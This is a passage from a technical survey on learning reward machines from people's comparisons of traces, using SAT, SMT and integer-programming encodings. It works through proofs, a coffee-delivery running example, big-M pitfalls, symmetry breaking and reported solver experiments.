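Both claims hold for the empty trace, which ends in state 1 and has no rewards. Suppose they hold for a trace u that ends in state p, and that label a takes the machine from p to q. Then d(p,a,q) is true, because we read the machine's transitions from the d variables, and propagation makes x(ua,q) true. The reward constraint makes o(p,a,r) true for the recorded reward r, so the machine gives the right reward at this step too.

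Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues also prove the converse, that the formula is satisfiable whenever a consistent machine with k states exists. Following such a machine along the recorded traces gives every variable a value, and these values satisfy the formula. An "unsatisfiable" result therefore proves that no consistent machine with k states exists.

The same argument works for comparisons if the second claim is changed to "V(u) is the machine's return on u". This holds for the empty trace because both values are 0. If it holds for u, then the active update gives V(ua) = V(u) + r(p,a), which is the machine's return on ua. The comparison constraints therefore apply to the machine's actual returns. The converse follows by the same reasoning as before.

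The proof also shows that the "no other state" condition in the second rule is unnecessary, because it only uses the fact that x(u,q) is true for the state the machine reaches. If the solver also made x(u,q′) true for some other state q′, additional equations would apply, but the correct ones would still hold. Neider and colleagues accordingly state the condition only for the empty trace. Stating it for every prefix makes the variables match their description and does not change which machines are possible.

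### What is lost when only the order of totals is known

Recorded rewards show which step was responsible for a difference. Suppose the traces in the running example came with the delivery machine's rewards, 0, 1 for cd and 0, 0 for dc. Label d would then give 1 after a c and 0 at the start, so the prefixes c and ε could not share a state. The comparison "cd is better than dc" is less specific:

r(1,c) + r(p,d) > r(1,d) + r(q,c),

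where p is the state after c and q is the state after d. Any of the four rewards could account for the difference.

For example, the rival machine from the first section gives 1 for the first c and for every later step, so it emits 1, 1 on cd. The recorded rewards for that trace would exclude it, but it agrees with both comparisons.

The order of returns may not even determine whether two rewards are the same. Hsiung and colleagues analyse this problem for Quintic. A reward is the difference between two returns, so comparing the rewards for the two deliveries in cdcd means comparing V(cd) − V(c) with V(cdcd) − V(cdc). In the delivery machine, the returns of c, cd, cdc and cdcd are 0, 1, 1 and 2. If the second delivery gave 1.5 instead of 1, they would be 0, 1, 1 and 2.5, which are in the same order, so no comparison among these four traces can distinguish the two cases.

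This is why Quintic, which starts with a separate reward variable for each sequence, sometimes has to guess. In the fixed-k system, the transitions determine which sequences share a reward variable. If the prefixes c and cdc both end in state 2, the deliveries that follow them share the variable r(2,d), so they must give the same reward.

### Returns as count vectors

For a given machine and trace v, let n(v; p,a) be the number of times the machine reads label a in state p along v. These numbers form the trace's count vector. Grouping equal terms in the return gives

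G(v) = sum over all p and a of n(v; p,a) × r(p,a).

With the transitions of the delivery machine, where state 1 is "empty-handed" and state 2 is "carrying", the count vectors are:

| Trace | c in state 1 | d in state 1 | c in state 2 | d in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cdcd | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| cd | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| dc | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting one row from the other turns a comparison into a condition on the rewards. "cdcd is better than cd" becomes r(1,c) + r(2,d) > 0, and "cd is better than dc" becomes r(2,d) − r(1,d) > 0. Once the transitions are fixed, the counts are known and every comparison is a linear inequality or equation in the rewards. But the transitions are unknown too, so a return written as a single formula would multiply unknown counts by unknown rewards. The guarded updates avoid this by adding one reward at a time.

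If a machine gives two traces the same count vector, they have the same return for any choice of rewards, so the machine cannot rank one above the other. Comparisons can also conflict when all the traces have different counts. In a one-state machine, for example, "cc is better than cd" requires the reward for c to be larger than the reward for d, and "dd is better than cd" requires the opposite. The differences in the counts of c and d are (1, −1) for the first comparison and (−1, 1) for the second, which add up to zero.

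By Gordan's theorem on linear inequalities, a list of strict comparisons rules out every choice of rewards if and only if some combination of their difference vectors, with non-negative weights that are not all 0, adds up to zero. If the list also contains "equal" answers, the combination can include their vectors with weights of either sign. The conflicting answers and their weights therefore form a short certificate that a set of transitions fails.

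With discounting, a transition used at step t counts for γᵗ⁻¹ instead of 1. In a one-state machine, cd then has counts (1, γ) and dc has (γ, 1), which is why the running example needed only one state with discounting.

### Replacing "greater than" with a gap of 1

Linear-programming and integer-programming solvers work with "at least" and "at most", not with strict inequalities. The usual remedy here is to replace V(v) > V(w) with

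V(v) ≥ V(w) + 1.

Requiring a gap of at least 1 instead of a strict inequality excludes no transitions and never increases the number of states, because any machine that satisfies the strict comparisons can meet the new requirement by rescaling its rewards. There are finitely many strict comparisons, so one has the smallest gap, g, between its two returns. Dividing every reward by g also divides every return by g, which makes every gap at least 1, leaves equal returns equal and keeps V(ε) at 0. If the smallest gap is 0.2, for example, multiplying all rewards by 5 is enough.

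By a similar argument, the rewards can be restricted to whole numbers. With the transitions fixed, the comparisons are linear conditions with whole-number coefficients and no constant terms. If any real rewards satisfy them, some fractions do too, and multiplying those fractions by a common denominator gives whole numbers that also satisfy them. This rescaling doesn't work for the puzzle about Alice's and Bob's ages, because it has constants such as "in 10 years".

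Whole-number rewards can also handle product valuations. Hsiung and colleagues give their solver, Z3, the resulting polynomial inequalities, which take more computation to solve than linear ones. They note that logarithms would make the problem linear but that Z3 does not support them. If the list contains only comparisons, one can instead solve the problem for sums with whole-number rewards and then replace each reward r with 2ʳ. The product along a trace is then 2 to the power of the trace's original return, so the traces stay in the same order.

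Rescaling fails if something other than the comparisons fixes the size of the rewards. Suppose every reward must lie between 0 and 1, and a person says that c is better than d and d is better than the empty trace. Rewards of 1 for c and 0.5 for d satisfy both answers. But if the better trace must score at least 1 more than the other, d needs a reward of at least 1 and c needs at least 2. Adding states would not help, because a machine reads the first label of any trace in state 1. The solver would report "unsatisfiable" for every k, even though a one-state machine fits both answers.

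One way to fix this is to make the gap a variable g, require V(v) ≥ V(w) + g for every strict comparison, and maximize g. A consistent machine with k states exists exactly when the maximum is above 0. If the rewards must come from a finite set, a fixed positive gap is also correct as long as it is no larger than the smallest possible difference between unequal returns. With permitted rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, all returns are multiples of 0.5, so requiring a gap of 0.5 is equivalent to requiring "greater than". With only 0 and 1, a gap of 1 is equivalent to "greater than", but no machine of any size can then satisfy the two answers about c and d.

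Known totals cause the same problem. In one version of Quintic, the teacher responds to a wrong machine with a trace and its true value, such as ba with value 8. This value fixes the scale of the rewards, so requiring a gap of 1 could exclude the right machine.

### The running example, solved

The answers are "cdcd is better than cd" and "cd is better than dc". With gaps of 1, they become

V(cdcd) ≥ V(cd) + 1 and V(cd) ≥ V(dc) + 1.

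For k = 1, every transition leads back to state 1, so d(1,c,1), d(1,d,1) and all seven x(u,1) must be true. The traces cd and dc then share the count vector (1, 1), so they have the same return. The second comparison becomes 0 ≥ 1, so the system has no solution.

For k = 2, there are eight d variables, 14 x variables, four rewards and seven returns. The delivery machine corresponds to the following solution, starting with the transitions and rewards:

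| State p | Label a | d(p,a,1) | d(p,a,2) | r(p,a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | false | true | 0 |
| 1 | d | true | false | 0 |
| 2 | c | false | true | 0 |
| 2 | d | true | false | 1 |

The values for the prefixes follow from these:

| Prefix u | x(u,1) | x(u,2) | Active update | V(u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | true | false | none | 0 |
| c | false | true | V(ε) + r(1,c) | 0 |
| d | true | false | V(ε) + r(1,d) | 0 |
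| cd | true | false | V(c) + r(2,d) | 1 |
| dc | false | true | V(d) + r(1,c) | 0 |
| cdc | false | true | V(cd) + r(1,c) | 1 |
| cdcd | true | false | V(cdc) + r(2,d) | 2 |

The comparisons become 2 ≥ 1 + 1 and 1 ≥ 0 + 1, so both hold with nothing to spare.

A solver could equally return different rewards. With the same transitions, the comparisons only require r(1,c) + r(2,d) ≥ 1 and r(2,d) − r(1,d) ≥ 1. Rewards of 1 for picking up a coffee when empty-handed, −1 for visiting the desk empty-handed and 0 for a delivery satisfy both constraints. The three traces again have returns of 2, 1 and 0, but an agent would gain nothing by delivering its last coffee.

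The reward r(2,c), for picking up a coffee while already carrying one, does not appear in either condition, because the machine never reads c in state 2 on these traces. A solver could set it to 1,000, and an agent trained with that reward would keep picking up coffee and never go to the desk. Minimizing the sum of the rewards' absolute values avoids this. With these transitions, the only solution is then the delivery machine's own rewards, 1 for a delivery and 0 for everything else.

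The two answers do not determine the transitions either. Two states and two labels allow 16 sets of transitions, and 12 of them can be given rewards that fit both answers. In the four that fail, both labels lead from state 1 back to state 1, so the machine never reaches state 2 and behaves like a one-state machine. In the other 12, cd and dc have different count vectors, so some choice of rewards puts cd above dc. Adding the same large amount to every reward then puts cdcd above cd, because cdcd is longer, and keeps cd above dc, because they have the same length.

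Additional answers narrow the candidates slowly. The answer "cd is better than ccc" rules out the rival machine with its original rewards, but its transitions still fit with different ones. If the machine gives 1 for every d after the first c and 0 otherwise, then cdcd has a return of 2, cd has 1, and dc and ccc both have 0. All 12 sets of transitions still fit the answers with suitable rewards.

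Suppose the person also says that cdd and cd are equal, since a second visit to the desk without coffee is worth nothing. The rival machine reads every label after the first c in state 2, so this answer makes r(2,d) equal to 0. Then "cdcd is better than cd" holds only if r(2,c) is positive, and "cd is better than ccc" holds only if it is negative, so the rival machine's transitions are ruled out. The answers also rule out the transitions of a similar machine that moves permanently to state 2 after the first label, whether c or d. The other ten sets of transitions, including the delivery machine's, can still be given rewards that satisfy all four answers.

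## SAT, SMT and integer-programming versions

The running example is small enough to check all 16 sets of transitions by hand. Larger problems need a solver, and each kind of solver takes its input in a different language. The rules about transitions and prefixes are easy to translate into any of these languages because they contain only true-or-false variables. The guarded update, "if x(u,p) is true, then V(ua) = V(u) + r(p,a)", is the difficult rule because it combines a logical condition with addition.

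### SAT: returns as binary numbers

A SAT solver reads clauses, which are lists of alternatives joined by "or". Propagation becomes one clause for every prefix ua and every pair of states p and q:

not x(u,p) or not d(p,a,q) or x(ua,q).

"Exactly one successor" becomes the clause "d(p,a,1) or … or d(p,a,k)", plus a clause "not d(p,a,q) or not d(p,a,q′)" for every two different states q and q′.

Rewards and returns must be encoded in bits. The user first chooses a finite set of permitted rewards, such as the whole numbers from 0 to R. If the longest trace has n labels, no return exceeds nR, so each return needs enough bits to represent nR. With rewards of 0 and 1, the running example needs three bits, because its longest trace has four labels. With only two bits, a return of 4 would wrap round to 0, and the solver could accept a wrong machine.

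For each prefix ua, extra variables w(ua) hold the reward for its last step. If x(u,p) is true, every bit of w(ua) must equal the corresponding bit of r(p,a). A binary adder then computes V(ua) = V(u) + w(ua), so the formula needs one adder per prefix instead of one for every prefix and state. The adder works from right to left, and each position has three input bits, one from each number and one carried over. The result bit is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1, which takes 8 clauses, and the carry is 1 if at least two of them are, which takes 6. On the last step of cdcd in the delivery machine, the adder adds 001 and 001 to get 010, or 1 + 1 = 2. To ensure that V(v) > V(w), further clauses require V(v) to have the 1 at the highest position where the two rows of bits differ.

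An "unsatisfiable" result now covers only machines whose rewards belong to the chosen set. A large enough set removes this limitation. Let m be the number of unknown rewards, which is k times the number of labels. If any real rewards satisfy the comparisons for some set of transitions, then so do whole numbers between −B and B, where

B = m(2n)ᵐ⁻¹.

This follows from Cramer's rule, which expresses a solution as ratios of determinants. The determinants come from differences between count vectors, and multiplying by the common denominator leaves whole numbers no larger than B. For the running example with k = 2, B is 4 × 8³ = 2,048, although the delivery machine needs only the rewards 0 and 1. For five states, two labels and traces of ten labels, B is about 5 trillion, which fits in 43 bits plus a sign bit. It makes sense to try a small set of rewards first and use the large one only to confirm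 that k is too small.

The ranked-outcome reading needs no adders, because ranks do not accumulate.

Binary arithmetic may be slow in practice. The closest evidence comes from *SMT-Based Active Learning of Weighted Automata* (Ferreira, Batz and Silva, 2026). In the weighted automata most like reward machines, each path has a total weight, and the automaton gives a sequence the smallest total among its possible paths. The learner receives exact totals, not comparisons. Ferreira and colleagues capped the totals at 100 and ran the solver Z3 on the same learning problems with fixed-length binary numbers and with integer arithmetic. With two hours and 8 GB of memory per run, the binary version ran out of time or memory on 121 problems and the arithmetic version on 15. Taking the smallest of several totals adds work that a deterministic reward machine avoids, so the gap could be different for comparisons.

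### SMT: logic and arithmetic together

An SMT solver accepts the guarded update unchanged. The d and x variables are Boolean, the r and V variables are rational, and the comparisons can stay as strict inequalities. Rewards need no upper limit, and exact arithmetic avoids rounding errors.

Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, used this mixture for noisy rewards. In one of their environments, an agent fetches equipment, collects gold or platinum, and sells it at a price that varies. A machine that reproduced every observed price exactly would have to memorise the noise. Their constraint therefore asks only that each observed reward be close to an unknown average. In the notation used here, if the agent observes reward s when label a follows prefix u, then for every state p:

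if x(u,p) is true, then |r(p,a) − s| ≤ ε,

where ε is a known limit on the noise. Corazza and colleagues solved these constraints with Z3, starting from one state and adding states until a solution existed. They ran their method ten times on each of two environments, and it learned the best behaviour in both. An earlier method for exact rewards timed out because it kept inferring larger machines. When they removed the noise, the methods performed equally well.

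Their constraints are easier than comparisons in one respect, which is that any failure can be traced to two observations that differ by more than 2ε. This is because each constraint limits a single reward to an interval, and intervals on a line have a common point unless two of them are disjoint. Comparisons involve sums of several rewards, so it may take more than two comparisons to produce a contradiction. It never takes more than m + 1 strict comparisons, where m is again the number of unknown rewards. For a two-state machine with two labels, that limit is five.

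The V variables also matter for speed. Without them, each return could be written as a single long formula. Ferreira and colleagues compared two similar encodings, one with a long formula per sequence and one with extra variables for the endings that sequences share. On problems with numerical weights and two labels, the long formulas worked for automata with up to two states, and the shared variables for up to six. The V variables apply the same principle to shared beginnings.

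### How a failed set of transitions becomes a clause

*Grammatical Inference as a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Problem* (Smetsers, 2017) describes the standard way to solve such mixed problems. The solver first replaces every equation and inequality with a true-or-false variable and gives the result to a SAT solver. If the SAT solver finds no solution, the original problem has none. Otherwise, a theory solver checks whether the chosen equations and inequalities can all hold together. If they cannot, it returns a new clause that rules out that combination, and the SAT solver tries again. Modern solvers save time by checking the arithmetic before the SAT solver has assigned every variable.

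For reward machines, the SAT part proposes transitions and traces the prefixes through them. This activates one update for each prefix, and the theory solver looks for rewards that satisfy the active updates and the comparisons.

Suppose a person gives two answers: "cc is better than cd" and "dd is better than dc". With gaps of 1, these are

V(cc) ≥ V(cd) + 1 and V(dd) ≥ V(dc) + 1.

Suppose also that the SAT part proposes transitions in which both c and d lead from state 1 back to state 1, so x(c,1) and x(d,1) are true. The active updates are

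- V(cc) = V(c) + r(1,c) and V(cd) = V(c) + r(1,d);
- V(dd) = V(d) + r(1,d) and V(dc) = V(d) + r(1,c).

Substituting them into the comparisons cancels V(c) and V(d) and leaves

r(1,c) − r(1,d) ≥ 1 and r(1,d) − r(1,c) ≥ 1.

Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2, so no rewards can satisfy both. By Farkas' lemma, whenever no rewards satisfy all the conditions, some weighted sum of the conditions gives a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. In this example, both comparisons have a weight of 1.

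The contradiction used only the updates that depend on x(c,1) and x(d,1). At least one of these variables must therefore be false, and the theory solver returns the clause

not x(c,1) or not x(d,1).

For k = 2, this clause rules out four of the 16 sets of transitions, because it applies regardless of where the transitions from state 2 lead. The matching clause for state 2 rules out another four. In the remaining eight, c and d lead to different states, so the person's two answers concern different rewards and can both hold. The clauses therefore force the machine to remember which label came first.

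A clause that excluded only the failed set of transitions would be correct but much less useful. With ten states and two labels there are 10²⁰ sets of transitions, and the two-part clause rules out 10¹⁸ of them. *Regular Model Checking Revisited (Technical Report)* (2020) likewise says that a good blocking constraint for learning automata with SAT solvers eliminates as many similar candidates as possible. Longer traces tend to produce weaker clauses, because a contradiction that depends on the states after 20 prefixes gives a clause with up to 20 parts.

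These clauses remain valid when the person adds more answers, because a new comparison cannot remove an existing contradiction. Keeping a solver's earlier work this way is called incremental solving. Ferreira and colleagues found that only 5 runs exceeded their time or memory limits with incremental solving, compared with 130 without it.

### Integer programming and the constant M

In an integer program, d and x become variables that are either 0 or 1. The rule for successors is d(p,a,1) + … + d(p,a,k) = 1, and the one for prefixes is similar. Propagation becomes

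x(ua,q) ≥ x(u,p) + d(p,a,q) − 1,

which forces x(ua,q) to be 1 when both variables on the right are 1. The guarded update needs a large constant, M, and two inequalities:

- V(ua) − V(u) − r(p,a) ≤ M(1 − x(u,p));
- V(ua) − V(u) − r(p,a) ≥ −M(1 − x(u,p)).

If x(u,p) is 1, the right-hand sides are 0 and together the inequalities give V(ua) = V(u) + r(p,a). If x(u,p) is 0, the inequalities only require the left-hand side to lie between −M and M, which has no effect when M is large enough.

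M = 2R is large enough if every reward lies between −R and R. The difference V(ua) − V(u) is the reward the machine gives at that step, so it can differ from r(p,a) by at most 2R. Each update covers only one step, so M does not depend on the length of the trace.

If M is too small, the program silently excludes good machines. The inactive inequalities then require the reward at each step to be within M of the reward for the same label in every other state. Let p be the state after c and q the state after d. Then

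V(cd) − V(dc) = [r(p,d) − r(1,d)] + [r(1,c) − r(q,c)] ≤ 2M.

The answer "cd is better than dc" requires this difference to be at least 1. With M = 0.4, the difference can be at most 0.8, so the solver would report that the running example has no solution for any k, even though the delivery machine has two states.

If M is too large, the search becomes slow. An integer-programming solver usually starts with a relaxed version of the problem, in which the 0-or-1 variables can take any value from 0 to 1. It then picks a variable with a fractional value, tries 0 and 1 in turn, and discards any case whose relaxed version has no solution. For k = 2, the relaxed problem can set every d variable to ½, along with every x variable for a non-empty prefix. Every guard after the first label then allows an error of M/2. When M is large, this is enough slack to accept any consistent list of comparisons,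 so the relaxed problem can't show whether two states are enough until the solver has fixed many of the variables.

A very large M can also lead to wrong results. These solvers generally use rounded arithmetic and may accept 0.99999 as equal to 1. If M is 100,000 and x(u,p) is 0.99999, the update can be wrong by 1, which is as large as the gap between a better trace and a worse one. The solver could then return a machine that does not reproduce the trace comparisons. To guard against this, one can run the returned machine on all the traces and recalculate their returns exactly.

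It is hard to avoid both dangers. To be sure of covering every possible set of rewards, one would have to make R as large as the bound B, which was about 5 trillion in the five-state example. Numbers that large are harmless in a SAT formula or in exact fractions but unusable as M. In practice, one has to choose a modest R and treat "infeasible" as meaning that no k-state machine with rewards in that range fits the comparisons. Many solvers also accept "if x = 1, then this equation holds" directly, so the user need not choose M, although the solver may still choose one internally.

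Integer programming is most attractive when there is something to optimise, such as the sum of the rewards' absolute values. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) formulated its learning problem as discrete optimisation for this reason. It scored machines by how well they predict the agent's next observation, rather than by agreement with rewards or comparisons, because the machines were meant to help an agent remember what it cannot currently see. In one of the paper's tasks, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, and the agent sees only the room it is in. A one-state machine can reproduce the rewards by giving 1 whenever the agent eats a cookie, but it does not track where the cookie might be, which a four-state machine can do.

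Toro Icarte and colleagues tried an integer program, a constraint program and two forms of local search, which repeatedly makes small changes to a machine and keeps the promising ones. Local search gave the best results, and a version with restarts found better machines than the tabu search they had used before. One could adapt local search to pairwise comparisons by minimising the number of comparisons a machine gets wrong. It could then find a small machine, but it could not prove that no smaller one fits the comparisons.

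### Which valuations stay linear

Linear arithmetic allows adding unknowns and multiplying them by constants, but not by each other. The sum is linear, and so is the discounted sum if γ is known, although the powers of γ become long fractions. For γ = 9/10, the eleventh reward in a trace has the coefficient 3,486,784,401/10,000,000,000. If γ is unknown, the update multiplies it by an unknown reward, so it is no longer linear. The simplest remedy is to solve the problem separately for several values of γ.

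The final class is easier still, because every constraint compares the ranks of two states. Any contradiction is therefore a cycle in which state 1 must rank at least as high as state 2, state 2 at least as high as state 3, and so on back to state 1, with at least one state required to rank strictly higher than the next.

The product valuation multiplies two unknowns, V(u) and r(p,a), and is the only one of the four for which Hsiung and colleagues needed a nonlinear solver. Ferreira and colleagues point out that nonlinear real arithmetic is decidable, so a solver can in principle always determine whether the constraints can be satisfied, but they left experiments with it to future work.

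Solving for sums and replacing each reward r with 2ʳ avoids nonlinear arithmetic, as before, but this logarithmic method works only if all the factors are positive. Suppose c is better than the empty trace, and dc is equal to d. A one-state product machine with a factor of 2 for c and 0 for d fits both answers, because the product stays at 0 after a d. With positive factors, the first answer requires the factor for c to be above 1 in state 1, and the second requires it to be exactly 1 in the state after d. The logarithmic method would therefore give a minimum of two states when the true minimum is one. It also cannot represent some known values exactly as fractions. A product of 8 becomes a sum of 3, but a product of 6 becomes log₂ 6, which is irrational.

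### Finding the transitions before the rewards

Another approach is to find the transitions with a SAT solver and then find the rewards, instead of solving for everything together. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) does this with data about an agent's behaviour, not with comparisons. The constraint that certain pairs of histories must end in different states doesn't involve rewards, so the SAT solver can use it without them. A separate step then looks for rewards that would make the agent's behaviour optimal.

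The first step can be fast. In one task, an agent patrols four rooms in a fixed order on a 4-by-4 grid. Histories of up to six labels gave 168,341 pairs that had to end in different states, and Z3 solved the problem in about 7 seconds. When Shehab and colleagues also assumed that repeating a label never changes the state, 7,264 pairs remained and Z3 took 0.8 seconds. With this assumption, all six solutions were the true machine with its states renumbered.

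A block-stacking task was more ambiguous. The robot had to build two arrangements in order while avoiding a third, and its behaviour was equally random after success and after failure. The SAT solver found more than 1,000 four-state solutions. With three states, it found only one machine, apart from renumbering the states, and that machine was smaller than the true one. Comparisons would add information that behaviour does not provide, because a person could say that the successful trace was better.

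Shehab and colleagues (2026) also removed the labels, so the SAT solver had to work out which grid squares share a label. In the patrol task, histories of up to nine steps produced about 414 million pairs, or nearly 25 GB of data. Solving took an average of 7,159 seconds, even though they used only a random sample of the pairs. They then tried an active method, which starts with short histories and looks for pairs on which about half of the remaining candidate machines disagree with the other half. This method used only 292,000 pairs and took 2,417 seconds to solve. The initial problem, with histories of up to six steps, took 2,350 of those seconds, so the chosen pairs added just over a minute.

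Comparisons of returns do not separate so cleanly into two steps. "cd is better than dc" implies only that the two traces have different count vectors, which does not guarantee that suitable rewards exist. It does not identify two prefixes that must end in different states. Whenever the second step failed, the program would have to return to the first and try other transitions, preferably with a clause that explains the failure, as an SMT solver already does. The two-step approach is more promising under the ranked-outcome reading, because each "better" answer identifies two traces that must end in different states.

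### What solver experiments show

The most direct comparisons of SAT and SMT concern a simpler problem, finding the smallest automaton that accepts one list of sequences and rejects another. Wieczorek, Strąk and colleagues (2021), in *Exact Searching for the Smallest Deterministic Automaton*, generated 70 such problems from random regular expressions. They allowed each method an hour per problem and counted every timeout as a full hour.

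| Method | Mean time | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| New SMT encoding | 187 s | 2 |
| Earlier SMT encoding | 378 s | 6 |
| SAT encoding | 752 s | 10 |

The difference in running time between the new SMT encoding and the SAT encoding was statistically significant (p = 0.00015), but the programs were written in different languages, which may have affected their times. The difference between the two SMT encodings was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.07). The new encoding's average advantage over the earlier one comes entirely from four problems on which only the earlier encoding timed out. On the other 66 problems, the earlier encoding was about 9 seconds faster on average.

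How the constraints are written can matter as much as the type of solver. Smetsers reconstructed models of five bank cards from recorded inputs and outputs, using two SMT encodings that differed only in how they limited the number of states. One listed the options ("state 0, or state 1, or …") and the other used inequalities ("at least 0 and less than n"). The list was faster on all five cards, taking 9.5 seconds for a VISA card compared with 289 for the inequalities. This result favours the true-or-false variables d and x over a single integer for each state, at least in Z3.

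None of these experiments included unknown rewards that have to be added up, and no published study appears to have tested SAT, SMT and integer programming against each other on comparison data. SMT with linear rational arithmetic is probably the best starting point for sums, since it needs neither a finite set of rewards nor a value for M, and its failures produce useful clauses. A plain SAT solver may do just as well for ranked outcomes, which require no addition.

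## Finding the smallest machine and what its size guarantees

Each solver run determines whether a solution exists for one value of k. To find the smallest machine, a program runs the solver with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops at the first k that has a solution. Verginis and colleagues use this loop with recorded rewards, and Quintic also raises its number of states step by step.

A solution at k and a failure at k − 1 together prove that k is the smallest number of states that can fit the answers. The failure at k − 1 also rules out every smaller size, because any smaller machine that fitted the answers could be extended to k − 1 states by adding states that no transition enters, which would not change its returns. In the running example, k = 1 fails and k = 2 gives the delivery machine.

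The first run takes little computation under the summed-return reading because the only unknowns are the rewards, one for each label. Linear programming either finds rewards that fit the comparisons or proves that none exist.

Under the ranked-outcome reading, the loop can often start at a larger k, because a chain of traces, each better than the next, needs one state per trace. The running example can start at k = 3. *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification* (Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto, 2016) describes a similar shortcut for automata that accept some sequences and reject others. It uses a quick search for a large set of prefixes that must all reach different states, and the size of that set becomes the first k.

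### When the loop must stop

The loop always ends if the answers contain no contradictory cycle. A contradictory cycle is a chain of "better" and "equal" answers that leads from a trace back to itself and includes at least one "better". Without such a cycle, a tree-shaped machine with one state per prefix fits every answer:

1. Put traces that the person called equal into the same group.
2. Number the groups so that better groups have higher numbers. This gives each compared trace v a value T(v).
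3. If the person compared the empty trace with anything, subtract its value from all the others, so that T(ε) = 0. Otherwise set T(ε) = 0.
4. Give every remaining prefix the value of the prefix one label shorter.
5. Let the transition from prefix u to prefix ua pay T(ua) − T(u).

The rewards along a trace then telescope to T(v). In the running example, dc has the value 1, cd has 2 and cdcd has 3. The tree gives a reward of 2 for the d in cd, 1 for the c in dc, 1 for the last d in cdcd, and 0 elsewhere. With a discount factor γ, dividing each reward by γ to the power of u's length makes the discounted sum equal T(v). For ranked outcomes, the values of T can serve directly as the ranks of the states.

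The loop therefore stops by the time k reaches the number of distinct prefixes, provided the user has not capped the rewards. That number is seven in the running example. With transition rewards, five states are enough, because no compared trace continues after cdcd or dc, so the last transition of each can lead to any state. Michaliszyn and Otop make a similar observation about samples that show only which interval each total falls in.

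If the answers contain a contradictory cycle, no machine of any size fits them, so the loop never ends. If the person added that dc is better than cdcd, the solver would report "unsatisfiable" for k = 2, 3, 4 and so on, with a larger formula each time. It makes sense to look for cycles before calling the solver. A standard graph search does this in time proportional to the number of traces and answers. If it finds a cycle, the program can show the person which answers conflict.

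Verginis and colleagues face a harder version of this problem because their agent's unreliable sensors may produce records that no reward machine can reproduce. They suggest limiting the number of states and keeping the last valid machine, but warn that a generous limit can waste a lot of computing time. With comparisons, the cycle check removes the need to guess a limit.

### Other ways to search over sizes

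Verginis and colleagues mention binary search as an alternative to raising k by one, which works because every size above the minimum also has a solution. With 1,000 prefixes, about ten runs would find the minimum, but the early runs would have enormous formulas. The propagation rule has k² clauses for each prefix, which is 25 when k = 5 and 250,000 when k = 500. Binary search must also show that the size one below the minimum has no solution, which is often the hardest run. A reasonable compromise is to double k until a solution appears and then search between the last two values.

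Binary search is more useful when the quantity being minimized has a wide range. Bordais and Neider (2025), in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting*, learn automata from accepted sequences alone. A one-state automaton that accepts everything always fits such data, so they fix a maximum of n states and look for the automaton that accepts the fewest sequences of up to 2n − 2 labels. With eight states and three labels, there are about 7.2 million such sequences, but binary search would need at most 23 solver runs.

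One can also minimise the number of states in a single optimisation. The user chooses an upper limit K on the number of states and adds a variable y(q) for each state q, where y(q) is 1 if any prefix ends in q. The constraints are x(u,q) ≤ y(q) for every prefix u and state q, and the solver minimises y(1) + … + y(K). In MaxSMT, "no prefix ends in state q" becomes an optional condition for each q. Afterwards the program deletes the unused states and redirects any transitions into them, since no compared trace follows those transitions.

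This saves programming effort but probably not time, because the formula has its full size from the start and the solver must still prove that one fewer state would not be enough. In an integer program, the relaxed problem helps little with that proof. With M = 1,000 in the running example, a relaxed solution can have 1/2,000 of every non-empty prefix in state 2 and use a total of 1.0005 states.

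Bordais and Neider provide some indirect evidence. On 28 samples of about 1,000 sequences each, their integer program, which minimises accepted sequences rather than states, was far slower than an existing method that calls a SAT solver repeatedly. They point out that the integer program was solving a problem at least as hard, so the type of solver may not explain the whole difference.

### Removing renamed copies

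State 1 is always the initial state, but the other states can be numbered in any order, so a machine with k reachable states appears in the search space (k − 1)! times, or 362,880 times when k = 10. These duplicates may not slow the search for a solution much, since finding any copy is enough, but a solver proving that no solution exists may have to rule out the same machine repeatedly under different numberings.

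The usual remedy is to number the states in the order a breadth-first search first reaches them. The search starts at state 1 and follows its transitions in alphabetical order of their labels, then does the same from state 2, and so on. In the delivery machine with an extra "just delivered" state, "carrying" must be state 2, because reading c in the initial state leads there.

Ulyantsev and colleagues turn this rule into clauses. A state's parent is the lowest-numbered state with a transition to it. Every state except the first must have a lower-numbered parent, and no state can have a lower-numbered parent than the state before it does. If two consecutive states have the same parent, the one with the alphabetically earlier label comes first.

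These clauses require every state to be reachable, so we can no longer add an isolated state to show that a failure at k − 1 rules out all smaller sizes. We can copy a state instead. There is always at least one transition that the breadth-first search did not use to discover a new state. We copy the state it leads to, including the rewards and outgoing transitions, and redirect the transition to the copy. The machine then has one more reachable state and gives every trace the same return as before.

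The numbering rule helps most when the solver has to show that no smaller automaton fits, as a proof of minimality requires. Ulyantsev and colleagues generated sequences from a six-state automaton, flipped 1% of the accept-or-reject labels, and had the solver look for a five-state automaton that would fit after correcting at most that many labels. When none existed, the solver took an average of 257 seconds without the rule and 12 seconds with it. For the next size up, it took 110 seconds with the rule, while fewer than half of the runs without it finished within half an hour.

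When labels are sets of propositions, putting them in alphabetical order requires a rule for comparing sets. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines one and reports that fixing the state numbering reduced search time.

### Smallest for the answers and smallest for the target

For a fixed list of comparisons, the loop proves that no machine with fewer states reproduces the teacher's answers. A stronger claim is that no machine with fewer states agrees with the target, the teacher's own machine, on every possible trace. Proving this requires equivalence queries, in which the program submits a finished machine and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample.

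The SMT algorithm by Ferreira and colleagues achieves the stronger guarantee for weighted automata by using exact values. It starts with n = 1 and one observation, the value of the empty sequence, and then repeats three steps:

1. Ask the solver for an n-state automaton that gives every observed sequence its exact value.
2. If there is none, increase n by one and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, submit the automaton to the teacher. If the teacher confirms it, stop. If not, add the counterexample and its correct value to the observations.

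Suppose the smallest automaton for the target has m states. It gives every sequence its correct value, so it fits any set of observations, and step 1 cannot fail when n = m. The algorithm therefore never tries more than m states. A confirmed automaton computes the target, so it has at least m states.

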